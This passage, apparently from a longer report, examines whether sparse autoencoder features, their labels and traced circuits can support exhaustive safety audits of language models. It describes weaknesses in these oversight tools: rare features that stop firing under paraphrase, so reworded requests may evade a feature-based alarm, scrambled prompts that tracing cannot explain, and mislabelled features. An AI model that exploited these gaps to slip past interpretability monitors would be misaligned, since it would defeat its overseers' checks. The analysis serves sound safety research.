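If longer training helps, runs might disagree only because they had too little data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and used Paulo and Belrose's test to compare each with a reference trained on 500 million. The table gives the percentage of entries shared with the reference for a Gemma model. ReLU here means the design that penalizes the strengths, and BatchTopK keeps the largest strengths across a whole batch of inputs.

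| Activations used | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28.4 | 2.2 |
| 25 million | 41.1 | 16.9 |
| 50 million | 47.3 | 28.9 |

More data clearly made the entries more reproducible. The first row also shows that good reconstruction is weak evidence that entries will match. With 5 million activations, the BatchTopK dictionaries preserved Gemma's predictions almost as well as the reference did, scoring less than one percentage point lower on the lenient measure that compares the damage to predictions with the damage from zeroing the activation. Yet in the one dictionary that Ghosh and colleagues compared entry by entry, only about one entry in 45 matched.

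These figures don't show whether agreement would eventually reach 100 per cent. Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small and large amounts of data, not dictionaries trained from different seeds. In two of the three matched pairs they describe in detail, the entry has the same position in both dictionaries, out of thousands of positions. This suggests that the runs started from the same random weights, in which case runs with different seeds would probably agree less. Paulo and Belrose's Pythia dictionaries were trained on 8 billion tokens, sixteen times as many as the reference dictionary here, and still shared only 42 per cent of their entries.

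Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, given enough data, the entries from two runs will match if certain conditions hold. One condition is that only one set of features is optimal, ignoring the order of the entries. This is close to what an auditor needs to establish. The condition fails in the example with 945 pairings, and no amount of data would make two runs agree.

### The same region with different axes

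Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of the disagreement. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in a new run. Reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions depended mostly on the stable features. The unstable ones added little, and most of them responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

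As a group, the unstable features occupied a region of activation space that reappeared from run to run, even though their individual directions did not, so they were not just noise. Similarly, two surveyors could lay grids over the same field at different angles, with no lines in common, and still locate every tree using either grid.

This greatly reduces the problem for someone who wants to know what a model mostly does. It helps an auditor less, because a feature that fires once in ten million tokens contributes almost nothing to average reconstruction, whatever it does when it fires.

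### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, attribute feature splitting to the training objective and change that objective. Their SAE contains several nested dictionaries. In their main experiment, on a Gemma model, these were the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 entries, and all 65,536. Each dictionary had to reconstruct every activation as well as it could using only its own entries, and training minimised the sum of the five reconstruction errors.

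A general feature now keeps its own entry. The innermost dictionary is too small to hold a separate entry for every kind of punctuation mark, so it does better with one entry for punctuation, and the outer entries can add the details. In the example of coloured shapes, an inner dictionary with six entries can hold the three colours and three shapes but not the nine combinations.

With an average of 40 entries active per token, the nested SAE needed one entry to capture a token's first letter, where a standard SAE needed three. It also reduced feature absorption, in which a general feature stops firing on cases that a more specific one covers. But it explained 70 per cent of the variance instead of 72, and training took about 50 per cent longer. When the researchers increased the dictionary from 4,000 entries to 65,000, the nested SAE improved or held steady on nearly every test, while other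 designs often got worse. They conclude that these faults are not fundamental to SAEs.

They have a strong case on splitting. But nesting doesn't make the list unique, since somebody has to choose the sizes of the inner dictionaries. If the innermost one had nine places instead of six, the nine combinations would fit, and the penalty would favour them again. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), nested training also doesn't guarantee that the same features will recur across runs or sparsity levels.

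### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of a correct list. They assume that a model has a fixed stock of M directions, called atoms, and that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most K of them. They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, the list is unique in a fairly strong sense. No other dictionary can describe every activation exactly with fewer than K entries at a time, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least 2K.

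The theorem does not rule out having two dictionaries for the coloured shapes, one with nine combinations used one at a time and one with six parts used two at a time, because the shapes are not "sufficiently varied". Colour and shape are either present or absent in that example, so "blue" and "square" always have equal strength in a blue square. Suppose instead that their strengths vary independently and one object has the activation 2b + s. A "blue square" entry can only raise or lower both together. The closest it can get is 1.5b + 1.5s, which leaves a squared error equal to 10 per cent of the activation's squared length. The theorem also requires every set of K atoms to occur together somewhere, including red with blue. Whether there is one correct list therefore depends partly on how freely the features of real models vary, which nobody has measured well.

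Peng and colleagues also prove that a growing SAE should recover the atoms roughly from most to least common, if it uses a suitable number of entries at a time. The theory predicts that many features of small dictionaries will persist in all larger ones, and that general features lost through splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough to hold both them and their special cases.

They tested these predictions on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for uses such as search. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 90 million texts. About 70 per cent of the directions in the 4,096-entry dictionary had a counterpart in all five larger dictionaries. In a separate test, dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their directions. The figure was never above 15 per cent for principal component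 analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation.

They also found that some general features weakened and then returned as dictionaries grew. In the smallest dictionary, one feature fired on 96 per cent of examples with the prefix "ab" and on most other examples starting with "a". In a dictionary of 2,048, the corresponding feature fired on only 24 per cent of the "ab" examples, because more specific features fired instead. In much larger dictionaries, a single feature again detected the initial "a" well. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller dictionaries use as many active entries as the largest, so splitting may come mainly from forcing an SAE to use too few active entries.

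In these results, a core of common features seems to recur across dictionary sizes and training texts, which makes it hard to argue that dictionaries are arbitrary. It is much less certain that this core ever grows into a complete list. The 70 per cent figure comes from a small dictionary, whose entries are mostly common features, and Peng and colleagues found that more common features were more likely to persist. Their guarantee is also weakest for rare atoms. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms whose recovery they can guarantee grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, though SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

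The starting assumption that every activation is exactly a sparse sum of atoms may also be false for models that generate text. If it were true, a large enough SAE with enough active entries should be able to bring its error close to zero. Gao and colleagues estimated that some error would remain for GPT-4 however large the dictionary, although they kept the number of active entries fixed.

### Cyc's chosen vocabulary

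Cyc's staff defined the units of their system themselves, so they didn't have to discover them. They introduced a term such as Dog or PeanutButter, and everyone writing assertions about dogs or peanut butter used it. They could also distinguish parts from combinations, because CycL's functions, such as LiquidForm, build terms for combinations out of existing terms. In the example with ten attributes, a Cyc ontologist would have entered the hundred values and let CycL form the 10 billion combinations.

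Feature dictionaries have a difficulty that Cyc did not, because the language model they describe doesn't run on them. Cyc's vocabulary was not the only one possible, and in Project Halo three teams each encoded the same chemistry in their own way. But an auditor of Cycorp's system could ignore the other two encodings, because Cycorp's program reasoned from its own assertions. Two research teams might train different dictionaries for the same language model, and neither dictionary could be called the right one on that basis.

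### A unique list or an adequate one

A finding that a feature exists doesn't require a unique list of features, since it stands even if another run fails to produce that feature. Whether an exhaustive guarantee requires one depends on what the auditor claims. Two dictionaries might describe a model equally well, though one has separate entries for "laboratory instructions" and "dangerous pathogens" and the other has a single entry for "laboratory instructions for dangerous pathogens". An auditor who checks entries one at a time will probably approve the model based on the first dictionary and object to it based on the second. "No feature in this model represents X" is therefore not yet a claim about the model, because its truth can change with the dictionary.

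An adequate list would be enough if the auditor made only claims that hold in every adequate list, just as the distance between two trees is the same on either surveyor's grid. Using the reproducible regions that Gerasimov and colleagues found, an auditor might be able to show that a whole region has no influence on some kind of output, whichever directions an SAE picked out within it. But people write labels for single directions, and a region containing thousands of directions is much harder to interpret. The auditor would give up some of the readability that made a list of features attractive in exchange for claims that other investigators could reproduce.

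An easier precaution is to repeat the audit with several dictionaries. This makes a clean result more convincing, but perhaps not by much, since SAEs trained with the same objective are likely to miss some of the same things. It also gives the auditor much more to read. If about a third of the entries in each of nine dictionaries appear in none of the others, nine dictionaries of a million entries would contain about three million features that appear in only one dictionary.

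## Labels: whether a readable name says what a part does

Whichever dictionary an auditor chooses, they mostly read its labels. The third premise of the argument for enumeration requires each label to state what its feature does on every input. Programmers had a version of this problem with the names in their programs long before anyone trained an SAE.

In 1976, eight years before Lenat started Cyc, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* about "wishful mnemonics", such as calling the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND. Ireson-Paine explains in a later summary with the same title that such names record what programmers would like a program to do, which may differ from what it does. McDermott's remedy, which Mitchell (2021) quotes in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, was to call the loop G0034 and see whether its programmer could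 still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding.

### Renaming Cyc's terms

McDermott applied the same test to stored knowledge. In one of his examples, which appears in Read the Sequences' *Truly Part of You*, a program records that happiness is a state of mind by linking the node HAPPINESS to the node STATE-OF-MIND. If the programmer renames the second node G1073, the program records only that happiness is a G1073, which McDermott thought looked much more dubious.

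If we replace PeanutButter with G0412 and Food with G0977 throughout the knowledge base in the peanut butter example, the inference engine still takes the same two steps, concluding first that Half1 is a G0412 and then that it is a G0977. The English names play no part in the reasoning. A term's role in Cyc comes from the assertions that mention it and the reasoners that act on it. PlusFn, for example, would still add numbers if someone renamed it, but not if someone kept the name and deleted the code behind it.

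Cyc probably does better on McDermott's test than the programs he was mocking. From two assertions, a reader could tell only that G0412 is a food that remains the same food when someone divides it, which is also true of soup. Further assertions that it comes from peanuts and that people spread it on bread would identify it as peanut butter. But some terms appear in far fewer assertions than others. If the only rule mentioning curiosity had been the one about why people pass on news, Cyc could have used the term only to explain gossip, while a person reading it would have thought of everything they knew about curious people. Each of Cyc's assertions means what its author wrote, but the engine can use only as much of that meaning as other assertions and program code supply.

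### How researchers write and score labels

A feature starts out with the kind of name McDermott recommended. Training produces feature 7,099, and someone adds a label later. This makes it possible to check the label against the feature's behaviour, and researchers have automated most of the work. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a common version of the method on 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE:

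1. Have a language model write a short description from up to 15 of the feature's strongest passages.
2. Assemble 100 test passages. The feature fires at various strengths on 50 of them, and the other 50 are a random selection of passages on which it doesn't fire.
3. Give the description to a second copy of the language model and have it guess, for each test passage, whether the feature fires.

The score is the share of correct guesses. Guessing at random would get 0.5, and an ordinary trained SAE averaged 0.90.

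A feature may fire on passages its label doesn't cover, or fail to fire on passages the label does cover. Either error could produce a score of 0.90. If all ten wrong guesses concern passages on which the feature fires, the label leaves out a fifth of the passages that activate it, and the feature may have a second role that auditors won't learn about from the label. If the wrong guesses all concern passages on which it doesn't fire, anyone who uses the feature to detect what the label describes will miss cases.

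The test is also much better at detecting the first error than the second. Suppose a feature's label names a subject that comes up in one passage in a thousand. The 50 silent passages are chosen at random, so about 95 per cent of the time none of them will be about that subject. In that case, a feature that missed half of all passages about its subject could still get a perfect score.

### A feature for words that start with S

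Feature absorption is one way a feature can fail to activate on text that fits its label. David Chanin, Joseph Bloom and colleagues studied it in *A is for Absorption*, using features for the first letters of words. A small calculation shows how training can produce it.

Suppose a language model represents the fact that a word starts with S by a direction s, and everything else about the word "short" by a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1. Ignoring its other properties, "sun" then has the activation s, and "short" has s + t. A dictionary with entries for s and t reconstructs "short" exactly with two entries, each at strength 1. The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by replacing t with the combined direction (s + t)/√2, which reconstructs "short" with a single entry at strength 1.41. The encoder then has to keep the entry for s at zero on "short", which it can do by taking the dot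 product of the activation with s − t instead of s.

| Word | Activation | Strength of "starts with S" | Strength of "short" | Rebuilt activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | s | 1 | 0 | s, exact |
| short | s + t | 0 | 1.41 | s + t, exact |

The saving is 29 per cent, the same as for the blue square. The SAE needed nine entries instead of six to save that much with the blue square, but it needs no extra entries here, because every occurrence of "short" starts with S and the word takes up one entry either way.

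The passages on which the first feature fires most strongly all contain words that start with S, so anyone would label it "starts with S". Those passages don't show that "short" is an exception. The number of exceptions a real feature has depends on the dictionary, as with the "ab" feature that Peng and colleagues followed across dictionary sizes.

The dictionary still contains the missing information, because the direction of the "short" entry includes s. But the label on that entry will probably just be "short". An auditor who relied on a feature labelled "questions about poisons" could likewise miss questions about the best-known poison, if that poison had its own entry. Cyc's general assertions also have exceptions, but its staff had to enter them, so a reader can look them up.

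### Features that go silent under paraphrase

A feature can also fail to fire when the same thing is worded differently. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a feature that fired on a passage still fired on paraphrases of it, a probability they call the feature's sensitivity. They trained SAEs on GPT-2, using the design that keeps only the k largest activations on each input.

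When text was reworded, common features kept firing 99.8 per cent of the time in the smaller dictionary, which had 3,072 entries, and 95.6 per cent of the time in the larger one, which had 12,288 entries and a larger k. Rare features kept firing 65 and 58.5 per cent of the time, respectively. If a safety team used a rare feature of the larger dictionary as an alarm, a user who set it off and then reworded the request three times would have an 80 per cent chance of getting at least one version through, assuming that the rewordings were independent.

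When Huang and colleagues varied k and dictionary size separately, size hardly mattered. Raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the sensitivity of rare features from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent, even though reconstructions became more accurate. This seems to happen because, as k grows, more features have nearly equal strengths around the cutoff between the k-th strongest feature and the next, so a slight change of wording can reorder them. Paraphrasing the text turned off 94 per cent of the features closest to the cutoff, compared with 0.6 per cent of those farthest above it. Changing the training objective to reward keeping the same features above the cutoff recovered about nine percentage points.

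In some of these cases, the feature should not fire. If a paraphrase replaces "short" with "brief", a feature for words that start with S should stop firing, and Huang and colleagues accept that some rare features track wording. But the rare features they tested fired on between 0.5 and 5 per cent of activations, which is common by the standards of a safety audit. They left out rarer features because there were too few examples to measure.

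### Known features and partly random dictionaries

In both kinds of error, the label badly describes a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues asked whether SAEs find the real features at all, which they could check only on data whose real features they knew.

Researchers generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, which served as the true features. About 20 were present in each activation. They trained SAEs of four designs, each with exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active at a time. When some features were much more frequent than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, almost all of them the most frequent. The fourth, which keeps the k largest strengths on each input, recovered 43 per cent. When all the features were equally frequent, the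 fourth recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none. In one of those three dictionaries, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a close match.

The artificial data may have been harder than real activations. It had one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the SAEs that the same researchers trained on a Gemma model used about one per fourteen. But its features occurred independently, which made it easier. The experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance with the wrong directions, but it is a less reliable guide to how many directions in a real dictionary are wrong.

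For the Gemma model, where nobody knows the true features, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose training they had restricted. In one version, the decoder's directions stayed at their random starting values. In another, the directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. In a third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so training could adjust only the threshold at which each feature fired and the direction it wrote.

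The comparison uses the best restricted version for each test. Its labels scored 0.87, against 0.90 for those of a fully trained SAE. Scores were also close on two other tests, probing and editing. Probing measures how well the single best feature can sort texts, for instance into positive and negative reviews. Editing copies feature strengths from one city to another, say from Tokyo to Paris, and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still says its people speak French.

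| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions close to random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single restricted version matched the trained SAE on everything. The most successful one still had plenty of room to learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can also have a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any other direction that training might move it toward. For comparison, two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues disagree, describing the possible adjustments as vanishingly small. A stricter version, with a minimum similarity of 0.95, gives their view some support, since it still scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on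 editing.

The result for the SAE with the random encoder is harder to dismiss, because chance largely determined what each of its features responded to. About 30 per cent of those features still had labels that scored above 0.7. This is probably because a language model already gives similar passages similar activations, so even a random direction with a high threshold will pick out passages that have something in common. A label can therefore predict fairly well when a feature fires even if the feature is not a unit of the model's own computation. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

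### How reliable the scores are

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined SAEBench, the collection of tests that most researchers use to compare SAEs. Two of its six measures of general quality failed badly. One deletes the features most closely tied to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this damages a classifier for that category more than classifiers for the others. With 500 features deleted, SAEs scored worse on this measure the longer they trained.

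The other measures were noisier than researchers had assumed. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design, three times each, and found that only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. The most reliable of the other three was a version of probing that uses 113 sets of text instead of 5.

By Chanin's figures, two label scores for an SAE on the same layer of the same Gemma model had to differ by about 0.016 before the difference was clearly more than noise. The gap between the partly random and fully trained SAEs, 0.87 versus 0.90, is larger than that, so full training probably does give slightly better labels. In Korznikov and colleagues' repeated runs, trained SAEs also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. The standard scores can therefore detect the benefit of training, but only weakly.

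Nobody has been able to check label scores against known features. Chanin checked other measures this way using artificial data, but an artificial feature is a random direction, with no English meaning to check a label against. Mitchell extends McDermott's complaint to benchmarks that researchers name after the skill they hope to measure, and many papers call the label score "interpretability". A plainer name would be "accuracy at guessing, on 100 passages, whether a feature fires".

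### What a feature responds to and what it causes

Most labels come from the passages on which a feature fires, so they describe what the encoder responds to but not what the decoder then adds to the activation. An auditor needs to know both, so even a label that predicted every firing would be incomplete.

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read each feature's effect on the model's output directly from the weights, without any text. They multiplied the feature's direction by the matrix that the language model uses to turn its final activation into a score for every possible next token. The highest values show which tokens the feature promotes. One feature in a Gemma model promotes "your" and its equivalents in Thai, Lithuanian and Korean, and another promotes words like "freezer", "ice" and "chilled".

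Liu and Deng found that, by thresholds they chose themselves, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models promoted a coherent group of words. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none did in the early layers, but more than half did in the last. Many early features in that model aligned with words they detected rather than words they promoted. Others may have an effect that no list of words can describe, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to.

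Some features have an effect that is easy to describe but no fixed output. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for the next token changed each time. In one task, the prompt contains a random string of words, then repeats part of it, and the model has to supply the word that came next the first time. A feature that helps with this will promote "enlarged" in one prompt and an unrelated word in another. "Copies the earlier word" would be an accurate label, but nobody could tell from it which word the model would produce.

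Few of the features that Hoang and colleagues tested had the same effect on the output everywhere. Features for facts, such as which country a city is in, had more consistent effects than features for copying or following rules, but even their effects usually varied along several directions. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the researchers found thousands of features for facts and between 4 and 78 for each copying or rule-following task.

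### Testing a label by intervention

Supporters of SAEs have a good reply to McDermott: researchers can test a suspect label by changing the feature's strength. Liu and Deng tested their lists of promoted words this way. In each layer they examined, they took 100 features that promoted a coherent group of words, removed each one on the passage where it fired most strongly, and measured the change in the score of its top word. They did the same with a feature of matched size that fired at the same place but had no such group. The first removal had the larger effect in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, typically by a factor of ten or more. For these features, researchers could predict an effect from the weights and then confirm it.

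Intervening on a feature can also show that its effect is the opposite of what its label suggests. Anthropic reports in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an account of the model's abilities and safety tests, that suppressing features labelled as security risk made unsafe actions more frequent. Someone who had only the labels would probably have expected the reverse. The result makes sense if the features fire when the model is processing something risky and make it more cautious. In that case the labels correctly described what the features respond to, but an auditor who took them to describe what the features cause might have suppressed them as a precaution and made the model more dangerous.

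This finding gives auditors a reason to test labels by experiment before acting on them, but an experiment covers only the prompts it tests. A feature that has the expected effect on each of 100 randomly chosen prompts could still behave differently on about 3 per cent of the others. Testing each of the 12 million live features in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet on 100 prompts would take 1.2 billion interventions. Computers could do much of that work, but the auditor would again be sampling inputs, which the list of features was meant to avoid.

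## Composition: from known parts to the behaviour of the whole

Even if every label in a dictionary were correct, an auditor would still have to work out what the features do in combination. An obvious objection to the fourth premise is that there are too many combinations to check. Even without counting groups of three or more, the 34 million entries in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet form about 5.8 × 10^14 pairs, and the 24.5 million assertions Cyc held in 2017 form about 3 × 10^14. Checking one pair per second continuously would take 18 million years for the dictionary and nearly 10 million for Cyc.

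### Why the count proves little

The same objection would apply to many things that people understand. A board with a hundred switches has about 10^30 settings, but if each switch controls only its own lamp, anyone can learn what the board does by trying each switch once. The number of settings matters only if the effect of one switch depends on the positions of others.

Most large systems that engineers understand fall between these extremes. Suppose 34 million parts come in groups of 100, the parts within a group all interact, and each group connects to ten others. That makes 1.7 billion pairs within groups and 1.7 million connections between groups. The total is about 340,000 times smaller than the number of all possible pairs, and a computer could go through them easily.

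Many pairs of assertions in Cyc have no term in common, such as one about peanut butter and one about Basque, so the engine can conclude nothing from the two alone. But Cyc also has very general rules, such as the rule that if one collection contains another, every member of the smaller collection also belongs to the larger one. That rule can combine with almost any assertion about what something is. A few such rules can therefore connect otherwise unrelated parts of the knowledge base.

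Language models have an advantage here, because few features are active at once. In a dictionary of 30 million features that Anthropic trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, an average of 235 fire on each token. These form about 27,000 pairs, compared with 450 trillion for the whole dictionary. But the active features change from token to token, and an exhaustive guarantee has to cover every combination that any input could produce.

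To show that most features don't interact, researchers first have to find the paths through which features could affect each other, unlike an electrician, who can confirm that a hundred switches are independent by looking at the wiring.

### Circuits for one task

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, linked SAE features into circuits for particular tasks. One task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject. Their method has four steps:

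1. Run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Record the strength of every feature, along with the SAEs' reconstruction errors, and measure how strongly the model prefers "have" to "has".
2. Calculate how fast this preference would change if each feature's strength changed slightly.
3. Multiply each rate by the difference in that feature's strength between the two inputs. This estimates the feature's effect. Average over many pairs of inputs and keep the features and errors with large effects.
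4. Estimate the effects of the connections between them in a similar way, and keep the large ones.

Changing features one at a time would give exact effects but require a separate model run for each. The estimate needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all the features together.

This shortcut can fail when a feature has to pass a threshold before it matters. Suppose a feature has strength 0 on "The teacher" and 3 on "The teachers", and the preference for "have" rises by 1 for every unit of strength above 2. The true effect of going from 0 to 3 is then 1. But at strength 0 a slight change does nothing, so the estimate is 0 and the feature drops out of the circuit. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the rate of change over ten strengths between the two values. Here, four of the ten lie above the threshold, so the estimate becomes 0.4 × 3 = 1.2.

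They tested the circuits by setting everything outside them to its average value and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. About 100 nodes (features or errors) preserved most of it in Pythia 70M, and about 500 did so in a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. With neurons instead of features, preserving half the performance took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. Removing a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' ability to do the task.

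These results suggest that few parts matter for one task, but they somewhat overstate how well the method works. Some nodes are reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret, and performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the most important of these. The test also left out the earliest third of each circuit, where features respond to particular words, because those words differed between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

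Because even a few hundred nodes are a lot to label, the researchers chose smaller circuits to study sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma. They found two pathways in each. One detects whether the subject is singular or plural and promotes matching verbs. The other carries that information past the words "that the teacher sees", so that "teacher" doesn't determine the verb. Much of the same circuit handles phrases like "the secretaries near the cars", and such reuse makes a system easier to understand. But these smaller circuits preserved only 21 per cent of the models' performance, so the explanation a person can follow leaves most of that performance unexplained.

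### Tracing one answer

Marks and colleagues explained a task by averaging over many sentences. Anthropic's researchers have since tried to explain the choice of a single token in a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents the method, which produces an "attribution graph".

They replaced SAEs with a related tool called a transcoder. An SAE describes an activation, while a transcoder imitates a calculation. It reads the input to part of a layer and predicts the output by way of sparse features. In Anthropic's version, each feature reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The researchers then build a graph as follows:

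1. They substitute the features for the parts of the model that process each token separately.
2. For the chosen prompt, they add whatever the features fail to reproduce as error nodes. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, so that the model takes the same amount of information from each earlier token as it did originally. The substitute now gives exactly the same output as the model on this prompt.
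3. They draw an arrow from each active feature to each later one it affects. The arrow's value is the earlier feature's strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. If "Texas" has strength 4 and a weight of 0.5, and "capital" has strength 2 and a weight of 0.8, then together they give "say Austin" an input of 2 + 1.6 = 3.6. (These numbers are invented.)
4. They remove the nodes with little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 per cent.
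5. They label the remaining features and group those with similar roles by hand.
6. They suppress or activate these groups in the original model and check whether its output changes as they expected from the graph.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives the best-known example, in which the researchers applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model used the intermediate step, though the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin. The researchers found such parallel routes in almost every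 prompt they studied.

Sometimes the routes are nearly independent. When the model adds 36 and 59, one set of features computes that the sum ends in 5, and another estimates that it is near 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the route that estimates the size of the answer stayed mostly intact and the model output 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. This kind of modularity would help someone predict the whole from its parts. But when the researchers suppressed the features for a final 9, the model output 91, although the same logic would give 92.

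### How often tracing works

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work. They describe their case studies as existence proofs and say their choice of examples was biased towards what their tools could handle.

The work is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, a million prompts would take 1,500 person-years, three quarters of the labour that went into Cyc. If the success rate stayed at about a quarter, about 750,000 of those prompts would still lack a satisfying explanation.

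Some failures occur because the method holds attention fixed. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which year the Second World War ended and gave it three choices, with 1945 as B. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that fires near the correct choice. It didn't show how the model identified that choice as correct, because that depended on the model's attention patterns.

Other failures come from reconstruction errors. The researchers also gave the model a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. They couldn't trace the cause of the refusal because nearly all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. This should worry auditors, since people trying to get around a model's restrictions often write strange prompts, which the transcoder is likely to describe worst.

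A graph can also omit something important because it includes only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default. When a question mentions someone well known, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, other features suppress the "can't answer" features and the model answers. To explain why it answered, a researcher has to notice that these features were inactive, among tens of millions of other inactive features.

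Finally, a substitute that gives the right answer may reach it differently from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by making the same changes to features in both. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. A graph is therefore most reliable for tracing effects across a few layers, but predicting the whole model's behaviour requires tracing them across many.

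### Why general connections are hard to read

Researchers would not need a new graph for every prompt if they could read the connections between features once and apply them to all inputs. The most direct part of such a connection has a fixed weight, the dot product of the direction the earlier feature writes to and the direction the later one reads from. But almost every pair of features has a nonzero weight, whether or not the connection ever matters.

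Random directions give a rough estimate of how many large weights to expect by accident. For directions of length 1 in 2,304 dimensions, the typical weight is 1/48, or about 0.02, and about 3,700 of 30 million weights will be larger than 0.08 in size. A real connection with a weight of 0.08 would be hard to find among them. Real features are not random, but Ameisen and colleagues ran into the same problem. When they listed the features most strongly connected to one that promotes the names of games, many of those features had no clear relation to games.

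This is the interference from superposition again, now between connections. It does no harm in ordinary use, because many of the features with accidental connections never fire together. Ameisen and colleagues used this fact to filter the weights. If feature i has strength a_i, feature j has strength a_j, and the weight between them is V_ij, the corrected weight is

V_ij × average(a_i a_j) / average(a_j)

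where the averages run over a large body of text. If the two features never fire together, the corrected weight is zero. If feature i typically has strength 1 when feature j fires, it stays at V_ij. After this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections made sense.

But after this correction, a weight of zero no longer guarantees that two features can't interact. It means only that they did not fire together in the sampled text. They might still do so on an unusual prompt, and the accidental connection would then affect the output. The filter also tends to remove genuine connections through which one feature prevents another from firing, because such features seldom fire together. Ameisen and colleagues consider this a deep problem for any account of how features interact in general. The suppressed "can't answer" features show why these connections matter.

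The researchers did better when they limited themselves to one subject, addition. There are 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so they could observe every relevant feature on every sum. In an 18-layer research model, 2,931 features were prominent on these sums, and they form 4.3 million pairs, which is few enough to explore. When the researchers looked only at features active on addition, they could interpret most of the connections. But checking all the sums revealed errors in labels they had written from samples of text. For example, they had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, when it represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

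More people can now work on these problems. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced software for making attribution graphs of openly available models. Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive viewer for the graphs, has also published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. This makes the findings easier to check, but each graph still covers only one prompt.

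Another approach is to train models with far fewer connections. Two layers of 1,000 neurons normally have a million connections between them. If training forces all but one in a thousand to be zero, only 1,000 remain, and most pairs of neurons cannot affect each other directly on any input. Researchers have found that language models trained this way have more readable circuits but less capacity. Like building models without superposition, this approach might produce a system that is easier to audit, but it doesn't help with a commercial model already trained in the usual way.

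### How hard it is to find a circuit

Better tools might remove some of these obstacles, but others seem inherent to the problem. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how the difficulty of finding circuits grows with the size of multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of every language model.

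One problem is to find a small group of neurons that produces the network's output by itself. A local circuit has to do this only for particular known inputs, while a global circuit has to do it for every possible input. Even a network of 100 neurons has about 10^30 possible groups, which is too many to try one by one.

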